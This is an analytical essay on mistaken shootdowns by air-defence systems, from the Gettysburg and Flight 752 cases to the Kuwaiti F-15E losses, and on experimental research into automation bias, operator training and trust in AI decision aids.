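The Navy has not named the people responsible or published their penalties, and The War Zone notes that Hodges's name is not in the released investigation. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him of his post, but the Navy also uses "relieved" for an officer who hands over command at the normal time. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and says it is unclear whether the Navy removed him for cause. Eyer wrote that Hodges had not been fired but that his career was over.

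A senior official told reporters that penalties ranged from taking away a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law, and that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, disagreed. He told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know the root causes, who was held accountable, and whether a lack of money had contributed. His argument is persuasive about the causes. The Navy could protect junior sailors' names and still disclose which offices had approved the faulty software and judged the ship ready to deploy.

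Eyer recalled that in the 2000s the staff who oversaw the Navy's surface ships spoke of "the sacrificial captain". He argued that blaming one commander satisfies the public and lets everyone else carry on as before. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem more generally in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest person may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system, even if that person had little control over it. Her examples included Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

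Parts of the Gettysburg case fit her description well. Hodges did not write the software, shorten the exercise or plan the strike. By Eyer's account, nobody had told Hodges which faults the Navy already knew about in the program his ship was using. Yet investigators blamed him most heavily, because he decided to fire.

That decision is also the main argument against using the term here. Elish is concerned with people who had only limited control, but Hodges could have held fire. He was responsible for knowing his ship's condition and making sure a new watch knew it too. Eyer himself accepts the old rule that a captain bears ultimate responsibility. The rule gives captains a strong reason to ask about faulty equipment before a battle, because they expect to answer for it. That incentive would weaken if investigators excused every commander whose equipment had failed.

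Another objection is that blaming one person does not make others less responsible. Investigators criticised the admiral and his staff as well as the captain. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk the group had accumulated. Few commanders put such an admission in writing, and it does not look like an attempt to protect everyone above the captain.

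Elish's idea is more useful as a warning that an inquiry may stop at the operators than as a defence of Hodges. The senior official told reporters that the Navy had acted against "all the operators involved". The Navy can remove a watch qualification only from someone who stands watch, and military law does little to discipline a company that delivers defective software. The Navy may have dealt with its engineers and contractors in other ways, but the public record shows only that it paid for the software repairs and praised the contractors for making them quickly.

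## Flight 752 and the Kuwait shootdowns: mistakes with less automation

Software contributed to the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, but two other incidents suggest that people can make similar mistakes with less automation. On 8 January 2020 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which is separate from the regular military, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three allied American fighters. In the Iranian case a person identified the target and decided to fire, and one press report describes the Kuwaiti case the same way.

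### What the Tor-M1 leaves to its operator

The fullest analysis of the shootdown is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team of officials who used both classified intelligence and public evidence. The IRGC used a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries radars and short-range missiles. Its radars find and track aircraft, and its software marks an object as a target if it meets set criteria. After launch, the vehicle steers the missile by radio, and the warhead explodes when it gets close enough to the target. The vehicle has a crew of three or four, including an operator who judges whether a target is hostile and fires the missile.

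The Tor-M1 automates most of the work of finding and hitting an aircraft but little of identifying it. The main screen on such systems usually shows an unknown object only as an icon. Some models have IFF, but Russian equipment may send its queries on a different radio band from the one airliners use, and the Canadian team could not establish what this vehicle carried. A camera might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although other lights near the horizon could have made them hard to see.

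IRGC procedure was supposed to make up for this. The operator had to report each target to a coordination centre, which would tell him whether it was hostile and whether to fire. If he could not reach the centre, he was not allowed to shoot. This is semi-automatic control with an extra check, but the check was only a rule, and the vehicle evidently did not prevent him from firing without approval.

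### Forty-three seconds

Iran's first detailed explanation was the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). The report lists four failures and states that the operator would not have fired on the airliner if any one of them had been absent. The crew had moved the vehicle without realigning its direction system with north. The operator's message to the coordination centre did not get through. He mistook the airliner for a threat, and he fired without permission.

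The alignment error added 107 degrees to every direction on his screen (Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave 105). The airliner was south-east of him, at 143 degrees, but appeared in the west-south-west, at 250. It was leaving Tehran, flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees, but the display showed it flying north-east towards the city from the direction of Iraq. The investigators' text gives this false course as 52 degrees. Binnie pointed out in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that their map shows 56, which matches an error of 107 degrees.

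The times below are Iran's, as the Canadian team reproduced them.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:54 | The crew moves the vehicle 100 metres |
| 5:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, with military approval |
| 6:07 | The crew switches the vehicle from standby to operation |
| 6:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects it |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre |
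| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
| 6:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 6:18:23 | The airliner crashes |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds from detection to launch, and he waited 20 seconds for an answer from the centre. After the first explosion, he had another 13 seconds before he chose to fire again. Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have made a missile miss by cutting its guidance in flight. The operator still had very little time, but the rule he broke required no quick judgement, because he was supposed to do nothing if nobody answered.

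The alignment error also should not have affected the airliner's apparent speed or whether it appeared to be climbing. The operator took it for a cruise missile, although a climbing target does not look much like a cruise missile approaching a city. Nobody outside Iran knows how clearly his display showed height. Experts suggested that he may have concentrated on a sector he had orders to watch, which appeared to face Iraq because of the misalignment.

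He also had reason to expect an attack. Around 2:00 that morning, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops. According to Hajizadeh, the air-defence network then warned units several times of incoming cruise missiles. The United States did not strike back that night, so those warnings must have been false. As on the Vincennes, the operator apparently read an ambiguous track as the attack he expected.

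The machine contributed to this mistake, because its crew had put false information into it and the operator believed what it displayed. But no computer classified the target as a missile, as the Patriot's computer had done in 2003, and the system did not fire automatically.

### Whether anyone could have noticed

Iran and Canada disagree about what the vehicle was doing before 6:07. According to Iran's final report, the crew left it on standby for more than an hour after the move, usually a mode with the radars off. If the radars were off, Flight 752 was the first departing airliner the operator could have seen on the misaligned display, and his superiors had almost no chance to notice the error.

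The Government of Canada's team found this hard to believe. A crew that expected an American attack was unlikely to have switched off its radar, and such a short move would not normally disturb the alignment. The team thought the vehicle had probably been working since soon after it arrived, around midnight. Four airliners took off between 4:54 and Flight 752's departure, and all of them would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. If the operator had reported them as the rules required, someone at the coordination centre should have seen that the positions he reported did not match the known flights.

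The Canadian version is a more plausible account of how a unit on high alert behaves, but it doesn't explain why the operator did not fire at any of the four earlier aircraft. The centre may have answered his calls about them, so the communication failure at 6:14 would have been the first. This is a guess, and the vehicle's recorders could probably show whether it is right, but Iran did not give the Canadian team access to them.

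It is also uncertain why the operator's call failed. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and considered overload more likely, because either the equipment or the staff could not handle so many messages. But an overloaded network should have affected other launchers too, and Iran reported no such problem. The team also could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

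If Iran is right, the shootdown looks a little more like one of Perrow's system accidents, with several failures coinciding within minutes of the radar coming on. FlightGlobal noted that Iran's investigators had apparently not examined the role of the airliner's delay. The flight was delayed while the ground crew unloaded baggage to bring the aircraft under its weight limit, and if it had left before 6:07, the launcher would still have been on standby. The case for calling the accident preventable is much stronger if Canada is right, because the organisation then had over an hour of evidence that something was wrong.

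### The open airspace

Under either version, the simplest remedy would have been for Iran to close the airspace over Tehran when it attacked the bases. Flight 752 would then have stayed on the ground, and the operator could not have shot it down.

Iranian commanders expected retaliation and had placed launchers near the capital's international airport. Yet the military rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner leaving that airport as low, while rating it high or very high near the Iraqi border. Its only precaution for departures from Tehran was to require military approval for each flight, starting at about 4:00. It approved Flight 752 less than 20 minutes before the IRGC fired at it. As on the night the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, the person who fired did not know what the aircraft was, although others in the organisation did.

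Closing the airspace would have prevented encounters with airliners altogether, while military approval could only lower the chance of a mistake in each encounter. Officials would not have needed to foresee a misaligned radar or a failed call, because closure protects passengers from every kind of error at the launcher, including the interactions that Perrow thought nobody could imagine in advance. Airlines would have had to cancel and divert flights. Aircraft already on their way to Tehran would have needed time to land or turn back, but Flight 752 did not ask to start its engines until almost four hours after the attack on the bases.

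At 3:40 that morning, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from the area, citing the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification". The notice did not go to Ukraine's aviation authority or to the airline. Iran published no warning to airlines until after the shootdown, even though it had lost Flight 655 in similar circumstances.

Foreign Minister Javad Zarif later described the decision to keep flying as both technical and political. Iran might have left its airspace open before its attack because a closure could have warned the Americans, but that reason no longer applied once the missiles had landed. Flights from the airport resumed at 7:49, about 90 minutes after the crash.

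Canada's Transportation Safety Board doubts that governments will restrict their airspace during a conflict without being prompted. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) cites the Dutch inquiry into Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. The inquiry found that states with an armed conflict on their territory do not restrict their airspace on their own initiative. If so, airlines need warnings from other sources, because restricting airspace, the most reliable remedy, depends on governments that are unlikely to do it.

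### Where Iran and Canada placed the fault

Iran blamed the shootdown on a misaligned radar and an operator's mistake, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Its investigators also found that ineffective risk management had "failed to protect the flight safety" of the airliner, as quoted in Werfelman's *Mistaken Identity* (2021). But they treated the errors at the launcher as unanticipated and regarded the military's conduct as outside the scope of an aviation safety inquiry.

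Fox and Van Themsche rejected that limit. They thought the misalignment was a plausible explanation, but said Iran had provided no evidence for it and had not explained how it happened, how well trained the operator was, or why his communication with command had failed. The Government of Canada's team went further and blamed senior civilian and military officials for creating the conditions in which he could fire, but it found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. Canada's Prime Minister accused the Iranian authorities of recklessness and incompetence.

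Canada's criticism of the open airspace is much stronger than its criticism of the coordination centre, because Iran does not dispute that the flights continued or that the military approved them. The criticism of the coordination centre consists largely of inferences about what "very likely" happened, since Canada's team could not question witnesses or inspect the vehicle. Readers cannot check the classified material, and the Canadian government was seeking reparations from Iran. The team also had information that the operator may have been an instructor on the Tor-M1, which would make poor training a less convincing explanation, but it could not confirm this.

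Iran's own investigators made a good argument in 2020 for looking beyond the operator. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran wrote that removing the people at fault would not prevent another accident if the conditions behind their error were still "lurking for others". It added that explaining an accident's causes does not mean the accident was inevitable. Perrow would agree with the first point. However, the final report did not apply it to anyone in the military above the operator.

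The operator only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. He had real control over the missile and broke a clear rule by firing it, but other people had decided that airliners would fly past his launcher that morning. By June 2021 Iran had indicted ten people without disclosing their identities or what they had allegedly done.

It is hard to tell whether Iran has corrected the weaknesses. In July 2020 its investigators wrote that the military had dealt with each of the four failures and that a repeat was now unlikely. They did not describe the measures, so nobody outside Iran could check that claim.

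### Three American jets over Kuwait

Closing the airspace over Kuwait in 2026 would not have been a practical remedy, because the friendly aircraft were there to fight. In its first statement, reported in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. According to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, one of the pilots had to be rescued again about a month later, when a missile hit his jet over Iran.

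Central Command did not identify the weapon in its first statement and said the cause was under investigation. "Air defences" can mean fighters on patrol as well as missile batteries on the ground. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired all three missiles. Central Command's statement neither confirms nor contradicts this. It also does not address what the shooter saw, whether the American jets were answering IFF queries, or what Kuwaiti controllers knew about their routes.

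If the Journal's account is correct, the case is a good example of a mistake in which the decision to fire involved little automation. A fighter's radar and missiles do much of their work automatically, but the pilot chooses the target and launches the weapon. The pilot would have had a chance to reconsider before each of the three launches, but they would probably still count as one mistake, because someone who has wrongly decided that a formation is hostile is likely to fire at all of it. If a ground battery was responsible, the incident may belong with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and would be weak evidence about less automated weapons.

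Older cases are stronger evidence on this point. The pilots who attacked the frigate Stark and the helicopters in Snook's study made their mistakes without an air-defence computer.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, but the cause is too uncertain for the loss to count as evidence yet. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cited people familiar with the initial review who suspected another American fighter. Central Command said only that it was investigating the cause. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet*, Iran's armed forces also blamed an American jet, while a semi-official Iranian news agency said the Iranian army shot it down.

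### The missing error rates

Flight 752 shows that crews can misidentify aircraft without a highly automated weapon. It does not show that automation is harmless, or that it would have helped. Testing either claim would require comparing crews who faced similar threats with different amounts of automation. The comparison would need to include the number of mistaken shots per encounter with friendly or civilian aircraft and the number of real attackers each group failed to stop, since a crew could avoid mistaken shots by never firing.

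Nobody can say whether Kuwaiti forces did better or worse than the Patriot crews of 2003 without knowing how many friendly flights the Kuwaitis had dealt with, and armed forces seldom publish such figures. The Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 coalition flights. Kuwaiti forces would have matched that rate if the three shootdowns came in 61,500 friendly flights, or in 20,500 if the three count as one mistaken decision.

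Shootdowns are also too rare to settle the question by themselves. Suppose one method produces half as many mistaken shootdowns as another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need enough flights to expect about 46 shootdowns with the worse method and 23 with the better one. At the Patriots' rate, that means more than 900,000 flights under each method. Even then the comparison could mislead, because armies tend to choose automatic modes for the fastest and most dangerous attacks, where any crew would make more mistakes.

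The question may also be too broad, because automation covers several different jobs. A Tor-M1 that checked its own alignment with north could have prevented the false direction, and one that received airline positions directly could have labelled Flight 752 correctly. A lock that required a code from the coordination centre would have stopped the shot, but it would also have disarmed the vehicle whenever communications failed in a real attack. A misaligned launcher that fired automatically might have destroyed the airliner sooner. These forms of added automation would not all change the error rate in the same direction.

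Near misses would provide much more data than shootdowns. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems, counted at least 89 militaries that use such weapons, and recommended that states open their operating practices to public scrutiny. The US Senate's 1980 report on nuclear false alarms set a precedent in an even more secretive field by including counts of the warnings that staff had evaluated. An air-defence force could publish how often its crews labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile and corrected the label before firing, without revealing how its radars work.

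## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Armed forces rarely publish how often their crews act on a computer's mistake, but a researcher can give many people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it. Such experiments provide some evidence that training and better displays each help people catch a machine's errors. They also show that people sometimes reject good advice, which in air defence could let a real missile through.

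### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before most of these experiments took place. The paper is mainly about industrial plants. It argues that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators must do the remaining tasks and take over when the automation fails.

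Operators who supervise automation lose the practice they would need to take over from it. Physical skills fade without use, and people best remember the knowledge they use often. A fault is also likely to call for unusual actions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

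People who take over suddenly also lack a current picture of events. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who must act at once has no time for that. The new watch on the Gettysburg similarly took over without knowing that the IFF was faulty.

Her most serious objection is that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than a person can and uses more information. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, even though the designers may have installed the computer because they thought human judgement inadequate for the task. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Her objection applies closely to the crew of a Patriot system in automatic mode.

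For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she recommended frequent practice on realistic simulators. She expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

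*Ironies of Automation* is mostly an argument supported by other people's studies. A plant also differs in an important way from an air-defence battery, because engineers can often make a plant safe by shutting it down, while a battery that stops firing may be destroyed.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge relied partly on the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied how long people can watch for something that seldom happens. In his best-known task, a person watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the few times it jumped twice the usual distance. Mackworth compared how many of these double jumps people caught early and late in the watch. Bainbridge cites his 1950 report for the conclusion that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

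That is discouraging for armed forces that, like General Vane, want crews to stay alert through a day of boredom. Shorter watches would help, but changing crews every half hour would mean 48 handovers a day, compared with six for four-hour watches, and crews can lose information at each one. Making operators keep a log would not solve the problem either, because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

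Her own answer was an audible alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Mackworth's finding helps explain how a crew might overlook IFF equipment that has gradually become unreliable, but not the loss of the British Tornado, because the Patriot crew noticed the false missile at once and believed it was real.

A more accurate computer also gives its operators less experience of its mistakes. Suppose a crew sees 200 warnings during a tour of duty and one warning in 500 is false. About a third of crews will see at least one false warning. If engineers reduce the rate to one in 5,000, only 4 percent will, and nearly every crew that sees a false warning will be seeing one for the first time.

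This is a good reason to simulate failures in training, but not to keep a less accurate computer. Even if crews had acted on half of the false warnings at the old rate and all of them at the new, lower rate, mistaken shots would fall by four-fifths, and better training could reduce them further.

### Soldiers and AI advice

The most realistic experiments on military decision aids found that soldiers trusted the computer too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses to help select targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", the tendency to reject a computer's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Participants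 showed this aversion particularly when an attack was likely to harm bystanders. Features that explained the computer's recommendations reduced it.

This experiment is better evidence about soldiers than the many experiments on students because of the number of participants, their profession and the copied interface. But it concerns selecting targets to attack, where a person who doubts the computer can often wait. The soldiers were also most cautious when they expected to harm bystanders. A Patriot crew that thinks it is shooting at a missile doesn't expect to harm bystanders, so it may not show the same caution.

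Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre also observed people making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. Their results suggested that people do not always give weight to information from an AI aid, although most researchers in the field assume they do.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the experiment closest to air defence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants made an initial identification, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as highly competent and others as less so. These descriptions, the difficulty of the task and participants' general trust in AI all affected how they responded.

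In Horowitz and Kahn's main result, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, while people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it gives operators confidence in a system without teaching them its limits. The experiment did not test this, though, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not teach anyone.

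In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken aid and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. The academy teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think such education probably helped.

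The size of the difference is encouraging, but education may not account for all of it. West Point selects its students, and attendance was not random. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. The public had also taken part at least two years before the cadets, when not many people had much experience of chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training caused the result. A better test would assign cadets at random to take the AI course before or after the experiment.

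The cadets performed the identification task differently from the public, so surveys of the public may exaggerate how readily trained soldiers follow bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public in the original study partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently.

Kahn and colleagues also present the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Fogarty's investigation does not support that description, because people, not the computer, had assigned the aircraft's identity.

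An experiment needs to measure both too much trust and too little, because they call for different remedies. Suppose a computer gives 900 correct recommendations and 100 wrong ones. A crew that follows 95 percent of the correct recommendations and 40 percent of the wrong ones makes 85 mistakes. A more suspicious crew that follows 60 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones makes 370. Researchers who counted only how often people followed wrong advice would rate the suspicious crew as better.

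### Experts, teams and wrong advice

Research on automation bias began long before AI advisers, largely with pilots and aircraft simulators. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

In an early experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied only on their instruments. People can therefore perform worse with an imperfect aid than with none, although these volunteers lacked a pilot's training and responsibility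 for passengers.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions could not prevent this bias. It also concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency, meaning inadequate checking of a machine. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention.

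Later work with radiologists is consistent with the review. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong advice from a computer made radiologists at all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. However, in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

These results limit what armies can expect from Hawley's proposal, based on field observation, to develop expert Patriot crews. They also suggest that adding people to a control room will not help much if everyone relies on the same display. However, training that cannot eliminate commission errors might still reduce them, and an army would gain a great deal from halving their number.

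The effect of a heavy workload is less clear. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let a computer do most of the task assignment when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. This seems to contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, but both may be right, because a busy operator can take some decisions back from the computer and still have no time to check the rest.

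A machine's good record makes the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. These measurements support Bainbridge's argument and fit Hawley's account of the Patriot after 1991.

### Practising on failures

If people trust a machine because they have never seen it fail, trainers can show them its failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process that involved several tasks at once. A computer warned them of faults and diagnosed the causes. During training, some participants saw the computer miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail.

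Those who had experienced the missed alarms checked more carefully for faults the computer had not reported, and they made fewer omission errors. A warning alone was less effective. But the training did not reduce commission errors or make people check the computer's diagnoses more carefully. They seem to have learned that this computer could miss faults, but not that it could misdiagnose them.

This suggests that air defence training must include the particular failure that crews are meant to catch. Practice with a radar that misses missiles may not make a crew any better at questioning one that reports a missile where there is none. The crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly practised on false alarms, so more training of other kinds might not have saved the aircraft.

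The experiment was too small to settle whether failure training can reduce commission errors. If it compared two groups of 12, and training cut the proportion of people making such an error from half to a quarter, it would have had at most about a one in four chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The finding on omission errors is stronger because the effect was large enough to show up in so few people.

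Trainers should produce these failures in a simulator, not in the equipment a crew uses in battle. Bainbridge considered artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators attentive, but warned that they would then stop trusting the system. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Training can prepare people for such faults only by teaching general strategies, such as comparing independent sources, and by having them practice solving problems with incomplete information. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

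General strategies are harder to teach and measure than a response to one known fault. Hawley's reports on unscripted Patriot tests suggest that the difference between the two also matters in the field.

### How much of the task to automate

Designers can also change how much of the work a computer does. The computer may collect information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it may do more or less at each stage. Researchers call the total the degree of automation.

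*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a trade-off they found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved performance while the machine worked but worsened it when the machine failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

For the meta-analysis, the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by each result. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

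| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness, or how well people knew what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

If there are no ties, a tau of −0.34 means that the more automated condition gave the worse result in about two comparisons out of three. Tau does not measure how much worse the result was, because a ranking counts small and large differences equally. Results also differed between experiments. Cummings and Mitchell, for example, found no loss of situation awareness in people who supervised several drones.

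The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared a computer that only interpreted information with one that also selected an action. The average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it mattered that they could take over later. The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both.

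"Breakdown" here also meant only that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. The Patriot computers of 2003 kept working and reported missiles that did not exist, so their crews had no obvious sign that they needed to take over. An experiment on breakdowns may therefore underestimate the danger of a machine that fails while appearing to work.

#### The nuclear simulator

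Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. It compared carrying out procedures manually with using three degrees of computer automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

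Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure in the plant, not a failure of the automation. A valve did not close, but the computer that guided the crews kept working, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had no measure of normal performance, and its test of awareness covered whether crews knew which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time. With eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions, the experiment might have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did show some of the expected problems.

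The objection about the valve is convincing, so the experiment is not good evidence against the lumberjack effect. But the objection does not make the meta-analysis better evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning cite Perrow for the view that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so researchers cannot safely predict one from the other. Perrow treated complexity as a matter of degree. Still, the gap between a student's computer task and a plant or warship is large. If laboratory evidence about the harm done by automation does not carry over to real systems, laboratory evidence for training and displays may not either.

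#### Who releases the weapon

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared arrangements much like the two modes of an air-defence system. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target, while the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. They made larger tracking errors under manual control than in either automated condition.

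This supports semi-automatic mode on performance grounds, because leaving the final decision to the pilot seems to have kept the pilot more alert. But the computer still identified the target, and a fast response does not show whether the pilot would have held fire if that identification had been wrong. The Tornado's attackers also had the final decision, and they accepted the computer's identification.

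### Displays and explanations

A machine can be easier to check if its display shows how the machine reached its conclusion and how certain that conclusion is. Researchers call this transparency. According to lecture slides on a NASA website, transparency can reduce the extra problems that a high degree of automation causes when the machine fails, because it helps people keep track of the situation. The TADMUS display for warships was based on similar reasoning.

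The meta-analysis found no evidence that clearer displays had reduced the harm from failures, but it included too few experiments to detect a benefit.

*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations made soldiers less averse to the computer's advice. That is an improvement when the advice is good. When the advice is wrong, an explanation could expose the mistake or make it more persuasive. An explanation of the Patriot's classification of the Tornado might have correctly stated that the track matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and had not answered an IFF query. A more useful explanation would have added that the criteria were very broad and that friendly aircraft often failed to reply.

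Bainbridge had doubts about displays that make everything easy. People remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, so an operator with an excellent display may learn less about the system behind it. She also worried that operators might lose, in an emergency, the computer display they had become skilled with. She suggested keeping the main information on displays wired directly to the instruments. On a warship, the crew would then have at least one way to identify aircraft without relying on the software that the other methods use.

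She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. That is difficult when a missile's speed determines how quickly the crew must decide. It would be easier in the hours before an attack, when a crew could check which sources of identification were working and which aircraft were due back.

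### How large the effects are

The experiments support several remedies, but they seldom measured the mistake that causes a shootdown, which is to act on a false identification.

| Remedy | Evidence | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Military education that includes AI | 236 cadets compared with 702 members of the public | Less than half as likely to trust a mistaken aid, though education may not be the cause |
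| Practice with missed alarms | 24 people in a process-control simulation | Fewer omission errors, no effect on commission errors |
| Less automation of the choice of action | Six of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis | Better performance after a breakdown, worse performance otherwise, amount unknown |
| Final control of weapon release | Simulated weapon release with partial and full automation | Faster responses to a monitoring task |
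| Explanations of the computer's advice | Israeli military personnel using a replica targeting aid | Less aversion to the advice |

The cadet comparison gives the clearest estimate of an effect's size. Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 illustrate what halving an error rate would achieve. The Patriot computers reported two nonexistent missiles, and each report led to a shootdown. If better training had made crews half as likely to act on each report, and the two cases were independent, the expected number of shootdowns would have fallen from two to one, but the chance of avoiding both would have been only one in four.

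To keep the chance of any shootdown below 5 percent in a war with two such reports, crews would have to act on no more than about 2.5 percent of them, one-fortieth of the 2003 rate. None of the remedies in the table has shown an effect that large, so an armed force would also have to reduce the number of false reports its crews receive.

Combat could make the effects smaller. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey and risked nothing by rejecting the advice, whereas the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and thought a missile was coming at them. Incentives also differ. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might make a survey participant reluctant to attack. Navy captains had the opposite incentive after the attack on the Stark.

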